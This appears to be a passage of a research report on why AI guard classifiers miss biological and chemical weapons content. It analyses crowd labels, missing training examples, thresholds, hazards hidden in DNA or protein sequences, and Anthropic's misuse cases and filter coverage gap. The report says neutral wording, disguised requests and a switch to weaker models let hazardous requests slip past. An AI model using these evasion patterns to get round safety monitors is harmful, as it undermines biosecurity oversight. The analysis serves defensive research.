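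OpenAI and Anthropic now offer vetted users more permissive access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research gives eligible organizations some dual-use help, while OpenAI continues to monitor them and block the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program applies less restrictive biology safeguards on several Claude models. These programs can reduce false alarms without changing how well a classifier distinguishes harmful text from benign text.

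### Possible misuse found by Anthropic

Evidence from real use is rarer than test results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a 30-day review of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not report how many were in each group or how often its classifiers blocked them, so the figure of 35 is not a count of misses.

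The report also contains five biological case studies, which Anthropic chose as illustrations. They show several reasons why a classifier might not block worrying research.

In one case, the biology classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The block led Anthropic to investigate. Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the same research program. The classifier may have missed those exchanges, but the report doesn't include how it scored them.

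Another researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models robustly block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic judged that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. More accurate labels for the stronger models' classifiers would not have stopped these exchanges.

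In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifier allowed the proposal because it focused on weakening a virus by deleting a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. A biologist would recognize both uses and might still be unsure which label to choose.

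The last two cases involved computational work on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These exchanges fell outside the classifier's rules, so they weren't classification errors.

The intent of the people involved was uncertain in every case. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. It banned the accounts it identified, explicitly citing violations of its regional restrictions for two of them.

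Two laboratories could send the same paragraph, one to develop a treatment and the other to develop a weapon. A classifier that sees only the paragraph must give both requests the same score, so it will either block the treatment work or allow the weapon work. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that safeguards will also need information about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate.

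### Traffic that bypassed Anthropic's classifiers

A filter can also fail because it never receives the text. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

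The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them lacked screening strong enough to exclude people seeking help with weapons.

This was a gap in coverage rather than a classification error. Testing the classifier would not have revealed it, because the classifier could have worked perfectly on every text it received. The share of hazards a company catches is the share that reaches its filter multiplied by the filter's detection rate. If 90% of hazards reach the filter and it detects 95% of those, the company catches 85.5%.

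Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent through the affected platforms. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming.

Sixty-two is a small number among 133 million exchanges, but Sonnet 5 was also acting as a classifier, and its miss rate on these messages is unknown. If it read only what people wrote and not Claude's answers, it would probably have missed harmless-looking questions that produced hazardous answers.

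## Testing the crowd-label explanation against its rivals

Crowd labels may cause some of the misses on technical weapons content, but no published study has measured how many. Experiments more strongly support another cause, a shortage of training examples. Classifiers trained on very different labels all do badly when the hazard is hidden in attached data, so better labels alone would probably not prevent those misses.

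The crowd-label explanation has five main rivals, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Crowd labels | Guards catch open requests but miss neutral technical text, and expert relabeling of the same training texts removes many misses |
| No weapons category, or too few examples | Misses fall when the developer adds the category or the examples, whoever labels them |
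| A base model that lacks the science | With the same training data, larger or scientifically trained models miss less |
| A hazard that appears only after analysis of attached data | Guards miss it whatever their labels or policy |
| A badly set threshold | A lower threshold recovers misses with few extra false alarms |
| A wrong test label | Experts who recheck the apparent misses find that many are harmless |

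### The case for crowd labels

No guard-model developer is known to have had scientists label its weapons examples. The known labelers were often well trained in the safety policy, but many would have had to judge a laboratory protocol by its wording. If they usually marked such protocols safe, a guard would learn to score them below text that is less dangerous but sounds more alarming, and changing the threshold would not correct that ranking.

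Research on annotation makes such mistakes plausible. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labeling as measurement whose errors depend on the text, the annotator and the circumstances. It criticizes the common assumption that annotators flip labels at random.

Ordinary quality checks might not find these errors. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a PhD student and an undergraduate, both in computer science, each checked 128 items from a guard dataset and agreed with 128 and 127 of the labels. This is good evidence that the labels look right to a careful non-specialist, but a label that is wrong because of the chemistry would probably look right to a non-specialist too.

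Test results also fit the crowd-label explanation, since many guards catch nearly all openly worded weapons requests but few hidden hazards. However, several of the rival explanations predict the same pattern. The crowd-label explanation also works only if annotators saw technical hazards. The first Llama Guard had only about 125 training prompts about weapons, including guns, and crowdworkers wrote them, so there may have been almost no technical hazards to mislabel.

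### Guards compared by label source

The largest test of guards on specialist text comes from Choi and colleagues, who developed ExpGuard. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia's coverage of finance, medicine and law, and GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three language models assigned the labels, and the researchers discarded any prompt whose label contradicted what they had asked GPT-4o to write. The training set has 56,653 items, including 19,907 specialist ones, and all 2,275 items in the test set are specialist.

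The table gives results for prompts, averaged over the three fields. The last column shows how much each guard catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

| Guard | Who or what set the training labels | Base model | Caught at usual threshold | False alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta's in-house red team | Llama 2, 7B | 41% | 1.4% | 71% |
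| Llama Guard 3 | Red team, other annotators, Llama 3 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 58% | 9.3% | 51% |
| Aegis, defensive | About 12 trained annotators | Llama Guard, 7B | 78% | 6.7% | 75% |
| Aegis, permissive | The same annotators | Llama Guard, 7B | 53% | 1.3% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma | Human raters | Gemma 2, 9B | 10% | 0.1% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Partly GPT-4 | Mistral, 7B | 75% | 3.2% | 78% |
| ExpGuard | Three language models | Qwen2.5, 7B | 90% | 2.4% | 91% |

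At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two guards that rely most on model-assigned labels rank highest. This is weak evidence against labels from people without technical training. The same process produced ExpGuard's training prompts and the test, which gives ExpGuard an advantage. The guards also differ in size, date, base model, taxonomy and amount of training data, and any of these could explain the ranking. The original Llama Guard, whose labels all came from people, does much better than Llama Guard 3, which comes last even though Llama 3 assigned some of its labels.

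How well classifiers catch weapons requests shows no clear relationship with label source either. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma both learned from human labels, but in the test by Waibl and colleagues, one was among the best at catching openly worded CBRN requests and the other was among the worst.

Even sorting guards by label source is error-prone. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a small guard trained on WildGuard's data, describes the original safety labels as human-annotated, although GPT-4 assigned many of them.

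### Missing categories and missing examples

A missing category can make a classifier fail almost completely. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.5% on ExpGuard's specialist prompts, and the 2022 model that Choi and colleagues cite had no category for fraud or bad medical advice. The effect is less clear for CBRN requests, since omni-moderation caught most of them without a CBRN category.

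Removing ExpGuard's specialist training examples lowered its F1 on prompts by eight points, which is stronger evidence that missing examples matter. The resulting 85.3% was still slightly above WildGuard's 84.4%, so general safety training accounts for much of ExpGuard's performance. On responses, removing the examples lowered F1 only from 92.7% to 92.0%.

Language models set all the training labels, so the eight-point gain did not require expert labels. But most of these labels were easy to get right, because the researchers knew which kind of prompt they had requested. The experiment doesn't show whether the examples would have helped as much if crowdworkers had labeled them.

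The quality of the examples matters too. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard on harmful responses written by a larger model instead of the original small one, its F1 on medical responses rose from 86.2% to 90.7%, but its average on general benchmarks fell by about four points. This supports the concern that a generator with little specialist knowledge produces poor training data, even when every label is correct.

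A few hundred suitable training examples can make a large difference for biology. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, trained a classifier called BioSafe-Guard on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 harmless protein-design requests. It caught 98.9% of 631 new toxin requests and flagged 1.0% of harmless protein requests. On the same requests, Llama Guard 3 caught about 84% of the toxin requests and flagged 11.3% of the harmless ones, while ShieldGemma 9B caught about 25% and flagged 9.3%.

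BioSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training requests closely resembled the test requests, and its detection rate fell to 92.0% when the requests were disguised. Its result also fits the crowd-label explanation, because the training data came from a protein database that specialists review by hand. BioSafe-Guard therefore had both more relevant examples and something close to expert labels, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

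### Scientific knowledge in the base model

Quan and colleagues provide an unusually direct test of whether scientific knowledge matters. BioSafe-Guard is based on a version of the language model BERT trained on biomedical papers. The team also trained an ordinary BERT on the same 600 requests. It caught 97.5% of the toxin requests, missing about 16, while BioSafe-Guard missed seven. Biomedical training therefore made little difference to detection.

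The ordinary BERT raised many more false alarms than BioSafe-Guard on a set of biology exam questions. With the ordinary BERT as a filter, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5% because so many questions were blocked. With BioSafe-Guard, the score fell only to 93.2%. Both classifiers rarely flagged harmless protein-design requests, which resembled their training data, so the ordinary BERT's problem was with biology unlike its training data.

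The base model also had a limited effect in other comparisons. Choi and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the ExpGuard data, and F1 on specialist prompts rose from 89.6% with 1.5 billion parameters to 95.3% with 14 billion. Even the smallest outscored every existing guard in the test. Three different base models of similar size scored between 93.3% and 95.6%.

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and WildGuard has 7 billion, but they share most of their training data. Zaratiana and colleagues report average F1 scores on general safety prompts of 87.7% for GLiGuard and 88.0% for WildGuard. The averages on responses are similarly close, although each model does much better than the other on some benchmarks.

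A lack of scientific knowledge therefore poorly explains why guards miss requests whose wording reveals the hazard. It may matter much more when a guard has to recognize a pathogen or toxin that the text doesn't name.

### Hazards hidden in attached data

The guards in LatchBio's test had labels from several sources, and none of the guards reliably separated hidden hazards from routine research. The two that read a written biosecurity policy, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, each caught at most 8 of 33 hazards. WildGuard, many of whose labels came from GPT-4, did only slightly better. LatchBio reports that WildGuard matched Shieldstral's best accuracy, 40 correct out of 73, and flagged 11 routine tasks, so it must have caught about 11 hazards.

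LatchBio doesn't list which hazards each guard missed, but the two policy-reading guards each missed at least 25, so they must have missed at least 17 of the same hazards.

This is evidence against crowd labels as the only cause. They may still contribute, because Shieldstral inherits many labels from older datasets and the source of gpt-oss-safeguard's labels is unknown. But neither expert labels nor an expert's policy can help much if the guard can't identify what a DNA sequence encodes.

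General language models have the same difficulty with sequences. Quan and colleagues tested five of them on answers containing protein sequences that specialist software had classified as plausible and probably toxic. The best model identified only 17.5%. Nobody made or tested the proteins, so the hazard is only predicted, but the software evidently detected something in the sequences that the language models did not.

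Complete AI systems that could open files and run software also missed many hidden hazards, so access to analysis tools doesn't fully solve the problem. Grok 4.6 did better, which shows that such hazards are partly detectable, but a model has to use its tools to look for them.

Models can also misapply a policy when the hazard is in plain text. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four general models one written rule at a time, including one on offensive wording and one on usable instructions for causing harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the models caught 84–96% of violations of the wording rule but only 29–77% of violations of the instructions rule.

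None of the four models had been trained as a guard on crowd labels, yet they too relied heavily on wording. However, the test has its own labeling problem, because GPT-4.1 scored the texts and formulas turned its scores into the answers treated as correct. On another dataset, answers produced this way for the instructions rule matched the original human labels only 70% of the time.

### Thresholds

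A badly set threshold explains many misses for some guards. ShieldGemma caught 10% of ExpGuard's harmful specialist prompts at its usual threshold and 55% at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless ones. For the first Llama Guard, detection rose from 41% to 71%. But a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 500,000 false alarms in 10 million messages.

Llama Guard 3, by contrast, initially flagged 9.3% of the harmless prompts. Lowering that rate to 5% also lowered detection from 58% to 51%.

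Large differences between guards remain even with the best threshold. ExpGuard caught 86% of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than any other guard in the table caught at 5%. The others must therefore rank more harmful prompts below harmless ones. Wrong labels could cause this, but so could missing examples.

On hidden biological hazards, no threshold made Shieldstral more accurate in LatchBio's test than a filter that passes everything.

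### Wrong test labels

Some apparent misses are labeling mistakes in the test. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a selection of GLiGuard's errors on five benchmarks of general safety prompts and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. For example, one benchmark labels a request for the driver's license number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as unsafe, and another labels the question "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe.

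Other items make no sense on their own. "Yes, that is the one" is labeled unsafe because annotators judged the conversation it came from, but GLiGuard received only that sentence.

The researchers didn't report how many errors were of this kind, and they were judging their own model. None of the printed examples is about CBRN weapons. Even so, the problem is probably common in safety datasets. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three language models relabeled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuard's, and disagreed on 12,327 (38%). The models also had to agree on the category of harm, so that figure is not an error rate.

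Wrong labels can't plausibly explain the largest failures on weapons content. Most systems caught nearly all of the openly worded requests, so most of the ones Llama Guard 4 missed were probably harmful. Experts wrote the hidden-hazard tasks, and three-quarters of those hazards would have to be harmless for wrong labels to account for all of gpt-oss-safeguard's misses.

Labeling errors could matter more for the harmful answers collected by Waibl and colleagues, who did not check the technical claims or have independent raters label the synthetic texts. They were testing for harmful intent, so a guard would score worse if it recognized that an answer about weapons was useless and let it through.

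The correct label for dual-use content can also depend on the user. For example, SecureBio's benchmark includes questions that a model should answer only for verified researchers.

ShieldGemma's 25% may also partly reflect a narrower definition of hazard than the one Quan and colleagues use. They count all 631 of their toxin requests as hazardous, and many of these concern animal venoms. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, is designed to permit much computational work on venoms and toxins.

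Test labels can also hide misses. If neither the training annotators nor the evaluators recognize a dangerous protocol, both will mark it safe, and a guard that passes it will be scored as correct. Zaratiana and colleagues' method can't find such cases, because it examines only items on which the guard and the test label disagree. Tests without expert labels may therefore understate the damage that crowd labels do.

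### Studies that change the labels

No published study appears to have trained the same guard model on crowd, expert and synthetic labels for the same CBRN texts, or to have had experts relabel a CBRN training set and then measured the effect of retraining.

The two Aegis guards, which differ only in their labels for the "Needs Caution" items, come closest to a controlled experiment on labels. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the defensive version caught far more of the harmful specialist prompts than the permissive one when both used their usual thresholds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, the defensive version caught 75.4% and the permissive one 75.6%. At a 1% rate, the defensive version caught 43.5% and the permissive one 46.0%.

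Changing the labels thus had almost the same effect as moving the threshold, and neither guard got better at separating harmful specialist prompts from harmless ones. This weakens the crowd-label explanation, which predicts that marking uncertain technical text safe should worsen the guards' ranking of prompts. But the experiment changed only the items that annotators found doubtful. If annotators had confidently marked a dangerous text safe, it kept that label and both guards learned the same mistake.

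*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* provides evidence that training data matters more than the choice of guard. People settled the disputed labels in its nine datasets, and the researchers then fine-tuned eight existing guards on part of the relabeled data. The guards' accuracy on a test set from the same sources ranged from 45% to 77% before fine-tuning and from 87% to 89% afterward.

The guards may have improved because the labels were better or because the guards had learned the taxonomy used in the test. The researchers did not fine-tune any guard on the original labels, so they can't separate the two effects. The improvement also didn't fully carry over to other data. Four of the fine-tuned guards had F1 scores between 37% and 66% on two datasets left out of training, compared with 90–91% on sources included in training.

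Another relabeling project found mainly the opposite kind of mistake from what the crowd-label explanation predicts. For *Protect* (2025), a language model reviewed the training labels for a set of safety classifiers and changed about 21% of them, in most cases because harmless items had been marked as violations. But the model may itself have missed neutrally worded technical hazards, and the data was not specifically about weapons.

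Some cybersecurity researchers prefer expert labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) matches known software vulnerabilities to methods of attack. It compares matches chosen by experts with matches derived automatically, then trains its classifier only on the experts' matches. This task differs from detecting dangerous requests, and neither set of labels came from crowdworkers.

### How closely ExpGuard resembles a weapons test

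In finance, medicine and law, as in weapons science, a reader who doesn't know the terminology can overlook a harmful request. But many of ExpGuard's harmful prompts contain a clue that a non-expert can spot. One asks how to "evade" a system that monitors calls, and another asks how to "mislead healthcare providers" about a scan. A laboratory protocol written in neutral language may contain no such verb.

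The experts' task also differed from a chemist's review of a protocol. Three bank employees checked each financial item with the language models' label in view and marked a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behavior or a way around the law. A chemist would have to decide whether the protocol works and how much it would help someone make a weapon. ExpGuard's prompts also contain no DNA or protein sequences to analyze.

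For these reasons, ExpGuard's test is probably easier for guards than neutral text about weapons. Its medical prompts are the closest match, and five of the seven guards in the table missed more of them than of the financial or legal ones. WildGuard, for instance, missed 30% of the harmful medical prompts, 25% of the financial ones and 20% of the legal ones. Greater technical difficulty could explain this, but no medical expert checked the labels, so some of the extra misses may be labeling errors.
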